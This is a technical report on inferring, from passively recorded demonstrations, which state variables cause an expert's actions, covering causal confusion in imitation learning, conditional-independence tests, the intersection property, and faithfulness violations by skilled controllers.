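# Inferring the causes of an expert's actions from passively observed demonstrations

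## Demonstrations, policies and what it means for a variable to cause an action

Inferring the causes of an expert's actions means working out, from records of what the expert saw and did, which recorded variables influenced those actions. The expert may be a driver, a doctor reading a chart, or a trained controller that keeps a robot upright. The problem involves both imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to copy behaviour, and causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. It is difficult because the records show only which variables were correlated with which actions, and a variable can be correlated with an action without causing it.

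A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the expert took in them. Each state is a list of n variables, X_1 to X_n, such as speeds, lab results or the positions of objects on a table. The expert policy is the rule by which the expert turns a state into an action, and it has the form

A = π(X_S, ε)

where A is the action, ε is random noise (a slow foot, a moment's inattention) and X_S stands for the state variables that the rule actually uses. The set S is the unknown. Variables in S are the causes of the action, and a variable outside S that still correlates with the action is a nuisance variable. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, draw the same line between causes and nuisance variables, and Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWAM*, use nearly the same equation for robots. A robot stacking blocks needs to know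 where the blocks are and what the gripper holds; the tablecloth appears in the camera images too and has no effect on the motion. For Cheng and colleagues membership in S is a fact about the function π. A variable counts if perturbing it can change the action, however strongly or weakly the two correlate in the data.

The equation assumes that the recorded variables include everything the expert systematically uses, and that the noise is independent of the state. A driver who brakes in response to an unrecorded shout may violate both assumptions.

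### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues introduce the problem with a hypothetical example. Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same demonstrations, one from images that include the car's dashboard and the other from images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the network trained on masked images drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up when the driver brakes, and the other network has learned to brake when the indicator is on.

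In a simplified version, time runs in short steps, say ten a second. At each step the state has two variables: P, whether a pedestrian is in the way, and L, whether the dashboard light is on. The light shows whether the driver braked one step earlier. The driver's action, A, is to brake or not, and the driver chooses it by checking for a pedestrian. So S contains only P, and L is a nuisance variable.

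Suppose a pedestrian is in the way half the time, that whether one is there changes from one step to the next with probability 0.01, and that the driver acts correctly (braking for a pedestrian, driving on otherwise) 99 times in 100. The pedestrian's presence then predicts the driver's action with 99 percent accuracy. The light, which the driver never looks at, predicts it with 97 percent accuracy, because a driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago was almost certainly braking for a pedestrian who is still there.

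### Graphs, equations and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets out the standard tools for distinguishing the pedestrian, which causes the braking, from the light, which does not. A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it. In the car example, one arrow runs from the pedestrian to the brake and another from the brake to the light at the next time step, but none runs from the light to the brake.

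Structural equations also specify the form of the dependence. Each variable has an equation with its parents and its noise on the right-hand side, which determines the left-hand side but not the reverse. For the car, the equations are L_t = A_{t−1} and A_t = π(P_t, ε_t), plus one for how pedestrians come and go. Many statisticians instead work with potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each possible treatment. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare that framework with equations and graphs and find that the three often lead to compatible conclusions, so the choice matters little here.

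An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing its usual equation and leaving all the others unchanged. For example, do(L_t = 1) means wiring the bulb to be on, which replaces L_t = A_{t−1} with L_t = 1. In the records, Pr(A = 1 | L = 1) is 0.97. But Pr(A = 1 | do(L = 1)) and Pr(A = 1 | do(L = 0)) are both 0.5, because the driver still brakes for pedestrians and one is present half the time. The gap between 0.97 and 0.5 is due to correlation through the pedestrian, whose presence affects both the light and the braking.

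Passive data are recorded without any intervention by the analyst, so they contain no such experiment, but they can show conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two doesn't change the probabilities of the other. For example, when a pedestrian is in the way, the driver brakes with probability 0.99 whether the light is on or off.

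Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent, given its parents, of every variable that is not one of its effects. The condition holds when the noise terms of the different equations are independent. A missing arrow then implies an independence that an analyst can look for in the data. Inferring a missing arrow from an observed independence requires a further assumption, such as faithfulness.

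With these tools "cause of the action" gets an exact meaning. A state variable X_j belongs to S if there is some setting of all the other state variables at which changing X_j by intervention changes the distribution of A:

Pr(A | do(X_j = x, X_rest = r)) ≠ Pr(A | do(X_j = x′, X_rest = r)) for some x, x′ and r.

A variable counts as a cause if it affects the action in some states, even if it doesn't in others. A pedestrian makes no difference to a driver who is already braking at a red light, but is still a cause because the pedestrian does make a difference in other situations. Holding all the other state variables fixed limits S to direct causes. If a walk signal sends pedestrians into the road but the driver never looks at it, switching the signal by hand would change how often the driver brakes. It would have no effect if the pedestrian's presence were held fixed, so the signal is outside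 S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that directness is relative to the choice of variables. If the pedestrian were dropped from the record, the signal would become a direct cause relative to the remaining variables.

Some definitions of causal importance put the boundary elsewhere. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the average outcome changes when an intervention moves a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The walk signal would score high on that measure, as an upstream cause does in one of the paper's test cases. A cue that makes a driver steer left on some roads and right on others could score zero. The measure is right for finding the average effect of manipulating a feature, but it does not give S.

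### What time order settles

Passive data often do not determine the direction of causal arrows. Suppose X and Z are correlated but become independent given Y. Three graphs fit this equally well: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. If we also know that X came before Y and Y before Z, only the first graph is possible, because later events do not cause earlier ones. Loranchet and Assaad (2025), in *Orientability of Causal Relations in Time Series using Summary Causal Graphs*, describe a search algorithm that uses this time order before it runs any tests. It points every arrow between different times from past to present, so only arrows between variables at the same instant can remain undirected.

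Demonstrations suit this reasoning well. The expert sees the state and then acts, so any arrow between a state variable and the action at that step has to point into the action. This holds even for the brake light, because earlier braking switched on the light that the expert sees. The light could in turn affect the present action, since a nervous learner might keep glancing at the dashboard. The argument does require a record with fine enough timing. If a logger writes one line per second and the light comes on within milliseconds, the same line can hold both the press of the brake and the light that it switched on, so the record doesn't show which came first. *Learning Causal Structure of Time Series using Best Order Score Search* (2026) allows arrows within a single time step for this reason.

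Once the directions are fixed, the only question is which state variables have an arrow into the action. The arrows among the state variables can stay unknown. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, prove that even cycles among them leave the equation for the action well defined. With n state variables there are therefore 2^n candidate sets of causes. The car example has four: neither variable, the pedestrian alone, the light alone, or both. Twenty variables give 1,048,576. Chen and colleagues train a pair of simulated robot arms on camera images, which a network first turns into 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, so the number of candidate sets has more than 46,000 digits. They call visiting each one intractable.

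A long list of candidates is not necessarily a problem, since an analyst can in principle judge the arrows one at a time. But the data may not single out one candidate. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved in 1988 that the probabilities determine the graph uniquely under four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates. Only earlier variables may cause later ones. Every combination of values must have positive probability. No unrecorded variable may act as a common cause. And the probabilities must satisfy the Markov condition and a minimality condition, roughly that the graph has no unnecessary arrows. Demonstrations with good timestamps supply the time order but don't guarantee the other three conditions.

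### The driver, the clone and the goal

People with a set of demonstrations may want to know what causes the expert's actions, what a program trained on the demonstrations relies on, or what the expert is trying to achieve. They often treat these as the same question, but the answers differ.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the expert's goals from the demonstrations as a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists it and behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's policy directly, as the two main kinds of imitation learning. Knowing the reward does not reveal S, because a driver who watches the kerb and one who watches the brake lights of the car in front can both be trying to avoid hitting people. In *Explaining by Imitating* (2023), Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues similarly object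 that a reward describes the task at too high a level to explain individual actions, and that inferring one usually means assuming the expert behaves optimally. Their own method, which they try on the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, models how a decision-maker's beliefs change with each observation and which action each belief tends to produce. This is much closer to asking what drives the expert, but the answer is given as beliefs about the patient's condition, not as a list of recorded variables.

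Reading S off the cloned policy is the more tempting mistake. The cloned policy is a model trained by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the recorded state, and plenty of software can show which inputs matter to it. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP split a single prediction into contributions from the separate inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most of these methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and interpreting the results as causal effects can lead to serious errors.

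Better software would not fix this. An engineer can flip the light in the clone's input while holding the pedestrian fixed, and if the output changes, the clone uses the light. That is a sound causal experiment on the clone, but it does not show what caused the driver's actions. Training rewards agreement with those actions, and quite different rules can match them almost equally well. For example, "brake when the light is on" matches the driver 97 percent of the time. A learner that picks out a lit bulb more easily than a distant figure may rely on the bulb, or on some mixture of the two. A clone may also ignore a variable that the driver uses. If the record contains the pedestrian's position from both a camera and radar, the clone may use only the radar, even though the driver relies on sight.

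Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguish explaining a fitted model from explaining the data behind it in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and argue that the right choice depends on the application. Explaining the data is still not enough to find S, because the light really is correlated with braking in the data. In one test case that Flaxman and colleagues built, a feature caused by the outcome gets a high SHAP score, even though manipulating it does not change the outcome. A clone that relies on such variables may do well on held-out records and then drive badly, a failure called causal confusion.

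### When the records are all there is

Passive inference is meant for cases where nobody can experiment on the expert. An experimenter could safely set a human driver's dashboard light by hand, but de Haan and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to put the driver into the dangerous situations that matter most. Hüyük and colleagues rule out live experiments in medicine altogether. Sometimes the obstacle is practical rather than ethical, because only records remain after the doctor has retired or the controller's code has been lost. The expert may also be a working machine that belongs to someone else, so an outsider can only observe what it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related problem for AI systems and derives bounds on what their behaviour reveals about the choices they would make in new environments.

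An analyst who can run the policy on chosen inputs has little reason to rely on records. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) tested two trained agents in a simulated T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the left or right end, and the floor type, grass or sand, always matched the pill's location. The agents looked alike to an observer, since each went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters placed the pill on the left independently of the floor type, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536. The second agent had been following the floor. When the experimenters set the floor type instead, it went to the end that matched the floor with probability 0.987 or more, while the first agent did so with probability close to one half.

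Déletang and colleagues conclude that pure observation cannot answer questions of this kind, but the maze supports only a narrower claim, that observation cannot tell the agents apart when the two cues always agree. The observed runs included only two of the four combinations of floor and pill, the two in which the cues agreed. If all four had occurred, the floor-following agent would have walked away from the pill whenever the cues disagreed, and an analyst could have told the agents apart by observation alone.

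## Testing each variable given the rest of the state

To tell the two maze agents apart from a record of all four combinations, an analyst would compare runs with the pill at the same end and different floors. The full-conditional test makes that comparison for every recorded variable in turn. It counts X_i as a cause of the action if A depends on X_i given all the other candidate variables. In symbols, the test accepts X_i if

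Pr(A = a | X_i = x, X_rest = r) ≠ Pr(A = a | X_i = x′, X_rest = r)

for some action a and some pair of states, (x, r) and (x′, r), that both occur in the demonstrations. If there is no such pair, A is conditionally independent of X_i given the rest, in short A ⊥ X_i | X_rest, and the test rejects X_i.

Each variable needs one test, so twenty variables need twenty tests, even though they form 1,048,576 candidate sets. *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search* (Soleymani, Raj and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to test each variable given the rest for problems such as finding the genes that directly affect a trait.

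The inequality matches the one that defined a cause of the action, but without the do(). Whether the test works therefore depends on whether an analyst can drop the do().

### When observing a state is as good as setting it

The two assumptions behind the policy equation are enough: the record contains every state variable that the expert uses, and the noise ε is independent of the state. Then, for every state x that occurs in the demonstrations,

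Pr(A = a | do(X = x)) = Pr(A = a | X = x).

The derivation, made here for a general expert policy, has three steps.

1. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equations for the state variables and leaves the policy alone. The action is then π(x_S, ε), with ε distributed as usual, so the left-hand side is the probability that π(x_S, ε) = a.
2. In the recorded steps where X happened to equal x, the policy received the same inputs. The right-hand side is therefore the probability that π(x_S, ε) = a, given that X = x.
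3. Since ε is independent of X, learning that X = x does not change the distribution of ε. The two probabilities are equal.

Call this common probability q(a; x_S). It depends on the state only through the causes.

*DRCFS* (Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for average outcomes when the noise is additive. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses the equality to argue that cloning recovers the expert policy given unlimited data and full coverage. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) likewise treats the expert policy as identifiable, meaning that the demonstrations determine it, when the imitator can observe everything the expert observes.

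Both assumptions matter. Quinzan and colleagues describe two processes that no test could tell apart, because they produce identical data. In one, Y copies X, while in the other, X has no effect on Y but the noise in Y is perfectly correlated with X. The same problem arises when an expert responds to an unrecorded variable that also affects the state.

In demonstrations, independence also requires that the noise at each step be independent of the noise at earlier steps. The brake light at time t reflects any slip the driver made at time t − 1, but this does no harm if slips are independent of one another. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, prove that when all the noise terms are independent, a variable's noise is independent of everything that is not an effect of that variable. The present state is not an effect of the present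 action, so it is independent of the noise in that action. But if a driver's inattention lasts for several steps, an unlit brake light while a pedestrian is in the road suggests that the driver is still inattentive, and the test could then accept the light as a cause of the driver's action.

The list of candidates also has to exclude anything the action affects. Suppose a driver errs once in 100 steps, and each line of the log records the brake light after the driver has acted at that step. The light always matches the action, so the pedestrian adds no information once the light is known. The light still adds information once the pedestrian is known, because the driver's errors can be identified from it. The test would therefore accept the light and reject the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian causes the braking and the light is an effect of it. Good timestamps let the analyst leave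 such a light off the list.

### What acceptance and rejection prove

Under these assumptions, the test never accepts a variable that is not a cause, whatever the coverage. The following proof was derived for this report. Suppose X_i is not a cause, and take any two states in the demonstrations that differ only in X_i. They agree on all the causes, so q(a; x_S), and therefore the probability of each action, is the same in both. This holds for every such pair, so A ⊥ X_i | X_rest and the test rejects X_i. If the other variables always determine X_i, there are no pairs to compare and the test rejects X_i by default.

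The argument doesn't depend on how the state variables affect one another. Their effects may form cycles, and an unrecorded variable may influence several of them, provided that any effect it has on the action passes through recorded variables. Soleymani et al. and Quinzan et al. both present this as an advantage over methods that try to recover the whole graph.

Finding all the causes is harder and depends on coverage. Suppose that X_i is a cause. By definition, there are then two states, (x, r) and (x′, r), that give the action different distributions when an experimenter sets them. With full coverage, both states occur in the demonstrations. The equality derived above applies to each, so Pr(A | x, r) ≠ Pr(A | x′, r), and the test accepts X_i. This proof is also derived here and treats the variables as discrete. For continuous variables, full coverage means positive density everywhere,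 and the policy must also respond continuously, because the demonstrations have zero probability of including a change of behaviour that occurs only at one exact speed.

The second proof uses only one pair of states, so it doesn't require full coverage. The test can detect a cause if the demonstrations contain two states that differ only in that variable and in which the expert behaves differently. If no such pair occurs, the test misses the cause. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence and its Application to Causal Discovery* (Peters, 2014) uses a similar condition to identify causal graphs with additive noise.

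The test needs some such coverage condition. In their central lemma, Quinzan and colleagues state that a variable passes their version of the test exactly when it is a cause, but they do not list coverage among the assumptions. If two sensors always give identical readings and the outcome depends on the first, neither reading improves the prediction once the other is known. Their criterion is then zero for both sensors, even though the first is a cause.

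An accepted variable is therefore a cause even if the demonstrations cover a small part of the state space, but a rejected variable may still be a cause whose effect appears only in states the demonstrations don't include.

### The brake light again

Now suppose that a pedestrian's presence persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and that the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the way. The light still shows whether the driver braked one step earlier, so it also shows whether a pedestrian was in the way then. Steps therefore fall into four kinds, depending on whether the light is on and whether a pedestrian is in the way now.

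| Pedestrian in the way | Light | Share of steps | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 0.45 | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 0.05 | Brakes |
| No | On | 0.05 | Drives on |
| No | Off | 0.45 | Drives on |

Anyone who predicts braking from the light alone will be right 90 percent of the time. To test the pedestrian, the analyst first looks at the steps with the light on. The driver brakes in all of those with a pedestrian and in none of those without. The steps with the light off show the same pattern, so the analyst accepts the pedestrian as a cause. To test the light, the analyst looks at the steps with a pedestrian in the way and finds that the driver brakes in all of them, whether the light is on or off. The driver never brakes in the steps without a pedestrian, so the analyst rejects the light as a cause.

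"Brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" lead to the same action in 90 percent of the steps, so collecting more of those steps cannot help the analyst tell the two rules apart. Only the other 10 percent, when a pedestrian has just appeared or just left, can distinguish them. At ten steps a second, that is about 60 useful steps a minute.

The earlier driving example gives the analyst fewer informative steps. The pedestrian's presence or absence carries over to the next step with probability 0.99, and the driver errs once in 100 steps, so pedestrian and light disagree in about 2 percent of steps, or 12 a minute. Half of these disagreements occur because the pedestrian has just arrived or left. The other half occur because the driver's error on the previous step left the light in the wrong state, so an expert's mistakes can improve coverage.

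### Minimality in place of faithfulness

Many methods for finding causal graphs assume faithfulness, which excludes any independence that does not follow from the graph. Both proofs instead used a weaker condition, minimality, which means that dropping any cause from S loses information about the action. Peters and colleagues define minimality for whole graphs. A graph is minimal if the Markov condition holds for it but fails when any arrow is removed. They show that this is equivalent to a condition on each variable and its parents, which for the action means that A depends on each cause given the other causes.

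Peters and colleagues also show that faithfulness implies minimality but not the reverse, with an example in which two causal paths cancel. A medical version runs as follows. A blood reading R equals a patient's weight W, in suitable units, plus a deviation D that has nothing to do with weight. The doctor corrects for weight and sets the dose at

A = R − W + ε = D + ε.

Heavier patients have higher readings, which raise the dose, but the doctor's correction for weight lowers it by the same amount. Dose and weight are therefore independent, even though the doctor uses weight for every patient. This violates faithfulness but not minimality, because among patients with the same reading, the heavier ones get lower doses. The full-conditional test compares patients with the same reading, so it accepts weight as a cause. An analyst who first discarded every variable uncorrelated with the dose would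 have missed this cause.

Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, argue that minimality is more than a preference for simple explanations. If causes are variables whose manipulation makes a difference, they argue, minimality follows from the Markov condition when the probability distribution is positive. It can fail when the distribution is not positive, as happens when some variables determine others. The second proof above has the same structure, because full coverage ensures that a difference an intervention would make also appears in the demonstrations.

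### The intersection property and the minimal sufficient set

Minimality concerns what a cause adds to the other causes. The test is stricter because the analyst also holds the nuisance variables fixed, and one of these might make a real cause redundant. If camera and radar always report the same position for a pedestrian, either report is useless given the other, but discarding both would lose the pedestrian's position.

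The intersection property rules this out. For two variables U and V it says that

if A ⊥ U | V and A ⊥ V | U, then A ⊥ (U, V).

Under this property, if U and V are each redundant given the other, then together they carry no information about A. The full property is the same, but with any further variables held fixed throughout. The camera and radar violate it, but it always holds under full coverage, when every pair of values of U and V occurs. If A ⊥ U | V, the probability of an action depends only on the value of V, so it equals some function g(v). If A ⊥ V | U, it also equals some function h(u). Hence g(v) = h(u) for every pair of values that occurs. When all pairs occur, we can hold v fixed and vary u over all its values, so h must be constant, and so must g.

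Peters and colleagues use this property to derive the full-conditional test from minimality. Let X_i be a cause of A, C the other causes, and N the nuisance variables. Since N contains no causes, A ⊥ N | (X_i, C). If the test rejected X_i, then A ⊥ X_i | (C, N) would also hold, and the intersection property would give A ⊥ (X_i, N) | C. X_i would then add no information about A beyond what C provides. That contradicts minimality, so the test accepts X_i.

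Their lemma assumes a positive density for all the variables together, including the action, which is stronger than needed here. A driver who always brakes for pedestrians violates that assumption, as well as the positivity condition in Pearl's 1988 result, because the combination of a pedestrian and no braking has probability zero. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, surveys conditions for the intersection property and points out that one of them restricts only U and V, so the action can be deterministic.

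The condition is also weaker than full coverage. Draw a dot for each value of U and each value of V, and join two dots if their values occur together. If the resulting graph is in one piece, the intersection property holds for U and V, because g(v) = h(u) for every joined pair and so all the probabilities are equal. Three values of U and three of V have nine combinations, and five can be enough, such as (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3) and (3,3). For two yes-or-no variables, the property can fail only if they always agree or always disagree. In the brake example, the test would still separate pedestrian from light if the analyst lost every step with an empty road and the light on. Peters proves that an analogous condition for continuous variables is sufficient, and also necessary in the sense that whenever it fails, some outcome variable breaks the intersection property.

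The intersection property also implies that there is at most one minimal sufficient set of variables for predicting the action. A set is sufficient if, given that set, the other variables carry no information about the action. Suppose that M and M′ are both sufficient. Given the variables they share, the rest of M makes the rest of M′ redundant, and vice versa. By the intersection property, both remainders are redundant together, so the shared variables are sufficient by themselves. If M and M′ were different minimal sets, their shared variables would be a smaller sufficient set than either, which contradicts minimality.

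With full coverage, S is the unique minimal sufficient set. The causes are sufficient because q(a; x_S) depends on nothing else, and the second proof shows that dropping any of them loses information. Without any assumption about coverage, the test accepts exactly the variables that belong to every sufficient set, by an argument made here. If some sufficient set leaves out X_i, then X_i adds nothing to that set, and so nothing to all the other variables together, and the test rejects it. Conversely, if the test rejects X_i, the other variables form a sufficient set that leaves it out.

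Textbook accounts usually derive uniqueness from faithfulness. For example, *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019), a survey of methods for choosing predictive variables, cites the theorem that under faithfulness a variable's minimal sufficient set is unique and consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If all the candidate variables precede an action, its set contains only its direct causes. Assuming coverage instead gives the same set without ruling out cancellations like the doctor's.

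### Running the test on a finite record

An analyst can fill in the four cells of a table for two yes-or-no variables, but holding nineteen of twenty such variables fixed creates 524,288 groups of states, most of which will be empty. Peters and colleagues list testing with large conditioning sets among the main practical difficulties of independence-based methods, and the full-conditional test always uses the largest set available.

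Quinzan and colleagues replace the table with two regressions. One predicts the action from the whole state and the other predicts it from everything except X_i. Their criterion is the average squared gap between the two predictions:

χ_i = E[(E[A | X] − E[A | X_rest])²].

In the brake example, with braking coded as 1 and driving on as 0, an analyst who knows both the pedestrian and light variables predicts the action correctly every time. With the light alone, the best predictions are 0.9 and 0.1. These differ from the full-information predictions by 0.1 in the 90 percent of steps where pedestrian and light agree, and by 0.9 in the other 10 percent. The pedestrian therefore has χ = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, nine tenths of which comes from the steps where the two disagree, while the light has χ = 0.

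To estimate χ, Quinzan and colleagues split the data into parts and evaluate the two models on each part after fitting them on the others. They then apply a t-test to the difference between the models' scores. The method's full name includes "double robustness" because a correction term makes the bias depend on the product of two estimation errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute only about 0.01.

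Soleymani and colleagues assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. To test a variable X_i, they predict both X_i and the outcome from the other variables, then average the product of the two prediction errors. For a cause with weight θ, this average is θ times the variance of the prediction error in X_i, and for any other variable it is zero. The method works only if X_i varies at least a little when the other variables are fixed. This is a much weaker requirement than full coverage, because a linear policy responds to X_i in the same way everywhere. The weaker requirement depends on linearity, though, and a driver who brakes for a pedestrian only when the car is moving does not have a linear policy.

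Both methods use averages, so they can miss a variable that changes only the spread of the action, such as darkness that makes a driver's steering shakier to the left and right equally. The additive-noise assumption excludes such cases. The general test would detect this one because it compares whole distributions. For a yes-or-no action like braking, comparing averages is equivalent to comparing distributions, since the average determines the distribution.

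The guarantee against false causes applies to the true probabilities, but an analyst has only estimates. If two of twenty variables are causes and each test has a 5 percent false-positive rate, the analyst should expect 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 false causes. A stricter threshold reduces that number but also misses more causes with weak effects.

### An input that no experiment reveals

Even full coverage and unlimited data leave one sort of input undetected. Let X be 0 or 1, let ε be a fair coin that also comes up 0 or 1, and let the policy be

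A = X XOR ε,

so that A is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. If X = 0, the action equals the coin. If X = 1, it equals the coin reversed, and a reversed fair coin is still fair. Hence

Pr(A = 1 | do(X = 0)) = Pr(A = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2.

The test rejects X as a cause of the expert's action, and an experimenter who set X by hand would also fail to detect its influence. A second expert who ignored X and tossed a coin would produce the same probabilities in every observation and every experiment on the state. The one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, hides a message in the same way, by combining each bit with a random one.

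Whether X is a cause here depends on the definition. X is an input to the policy function π, so it belongs to S if S is defined by those inputs, as Cheng and colleagues define it. It doesn't belong if S is defined by changes in the action's distribution. The philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause, as Eberhardt quotes it, requires a possible intervention that changes the effect "or the probability distribution" of the effect with everything else fixed. Under the XOR policy, X meets only the first of these alternatives, because flipping X always flips the action when the coin's result is fixed but doesn't change the action's distribution averaged over coin tosses.

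*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of causal question: seeing, doing and imagining. The XOR effect appears only at the third level, in claims about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Peters and colleagues give another example of the gap between doing and imagining. Two models with the same inputs (two fair bits and a noise term that is 0, 1 or 2) agree on every observation and every intervention. In both models, when the bits differ, the outcome copies one of them, and the noise determines which. When the bits are equal, the outcome is the noise itself in one model and 2 minus the noise in the other. If the bits were 1 and 0 and the outcome was 0, the noise must have been 0. Had the first bit been 0 instead, the outcome would have been 0 in one model and 2 in the other.

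Leaving out the XOR input X does not worsen predictions of what an expert will do, either in the recorded conditions or under new settings of the state. The omission could matter to a patient who wants to know whether a different test result would have changed the treatment that day. X also stays hidden only if the coin is fair and its results are unrecorded. If the coin comes up 1 with probability 0.6, the action is 1 with probability 0.6 when X = 0 and 0.4 when X = 1, and the test accepts X given enough data. If the coin is fair but its results are recorded, the test accepts both X and the coin, although X alone is uncorrelated with the action.

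## What faithfulness assumes and how skilled control violates it

The full-conditional test doesn't need faithfulness because it holds all the other variables fixed. Large conditioning sets need large samples, so many search methods condition on smaller sets or begin by discarding every variable that is uncorrelated with the action. These shortcuts rely on faithfulness, which a skilled expert can violate.

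### The Markov condition and its converse

The Markov condition and faithfulness both connect a causal graph to probabilities through a rule called d-separation. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable on the path where two arrowheads meet. A set of variables Z blocks a path if Z contains a non-collider on it, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

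*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines the Markov condition as the requirement that every d-separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the distribution. Faithfulness is the converse requirement, that every conditional independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph.

In the car example, a path runs from the brake light back to the earlier braking and the earlier pedestrian, then forward to the present pedestrian and the present braking. Conditioning on whether a pedestrian is there now blocks this path, so the Markov condition implies that the light and the present braking are then independent. Without that conditioning, the path is open, and faithfulness implies that they are dependent.

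An analyst needs faithfulness to remove arrows from a causal graph. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, points out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no d-separations, so it satisfies the Markov condition whatever the data look like. If a driver's braking is independent of the car's speed, the Markov condition still permits an arrow from speed to braking, but faithfulness rules it out.

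### The measure-zero argument

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations are improbable. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, illustrate it with three variables:

X_1 = ε_1
X_2 = aX_1 + ε_2
X_3 = bX_1 + cX_2 + ε_3

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The covariance of X_1 and X_3 is b + ac, where b comes from the direct arrow and ac from the route through X_2. If b = −ac, the two variables are independent even though X_1 affects X_3 along both routes. The doctor who corrected a blood reading for the patient's weight produced such a cancellation.

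The values (a, b, c) define a point in a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. The points where b = −ac form a curved surface, which has no volume. Every other unfaithful independence also confines the point to a surface, and a finite number of surfaces still has no volume. The probability of an unfaithful result is therefore zero if the point comes from any distribution with a density. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines made this argument for linear models in 1993. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (Meek, 1995) extended it to discrete variables, and *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) gives a version that doesn't assume any particular family of distributions.

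The parameter values that violate faithfulness form a surface with zero volume, but violations have zero probability only if nothing pushes the parameters towards that surface. Weinberger recounts a counterexample by the philosopher Daniel Steel. City planners improve the roads, expect people to drive faster, and hire just enough police to offset the extra deaths. Road quality then has no net effect on deaths, because the planners chose one parameter to cancel the others. *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters* (Andersen, 2013) argues that evolved systems are also highly likely to violate faithfulness, because they contain mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium.

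Experts often have the same goal as the planners. A driver who steers against a crosswind is trying to make the car's position independent of the wind, and a better driver cancels more of the wind's effect.

### A controller that hides its own cause

The measure-zero argument at least implies that a small change in the parameters would restore the correlation. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes control systems in which it would not. The simplest is an integrating controller, which adjusts its output at a rate proportional to the current error:

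dA/dt = k(R − Y)
Y = A + D

In a simplified cruise control, R is the set speed, Y is the actual speed, A is the engine's contribution, and D is the contribution of hills and wind. The controller responds to the error R − Y and has no sensor for D. Y and A therefore affect each other directly, D affects Y directly, and D affects A only through Y.

Kennaway held R at 0 and set the gain k to 100, so that the controller settled within about 1/k = 0.01 seconds. The disturbance D was a smooth random signal with standard deviation 1, and its values were uncorrelated at times at least a second apart. The simulation covered 1,000 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds.

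| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Action A and controlled variable Y | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Controlled variable Y and disturbance D | Yes, from D to Y | 0.043 |
| Action A and disturbance D | No, only through Y | −0.999 |

Directly linked variables are almost uncorrelated, while the action and the disturbance, which have no direct link, are almost perfectly correlated. An analyst who screened variables by their correlation with the action would keep the disturbance, which the controller cannot sense, and discard the variable the controller responds to.

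The explanation starts from the controller's equation. With R = 0 it reads dA/dt = −kY, so Y is the rate of change of A, up to a constant factor. A quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because

∫ A (dA/dt) dt = ½[A(end)² − A(start)²].

The right-hand side stays bounded however long the run lasts, so the average product of A and dA/dt tends to zero. This means the output rises through any given level about as often as it falls through it. The level alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the output is rising or falling, and hence the sign of the error.

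We can derive the other two correlations from this one. Multiplying Y = A + D by Y and averaging shows that the variance of Y equals its covariance with D, because A and Y are uncorrelated. The correlation of Y and D is therefore the standard deviation of Y divided by that of D. Kennaway reports that D varied 23.2 times as much as Y, which gives a correlation of 1/23.2, or 0.043. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, but this one is not zero, and it shrinks as control improves. Since D = Y − A, and A and Y are uncorrelated, the correlation of A and D is −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999.

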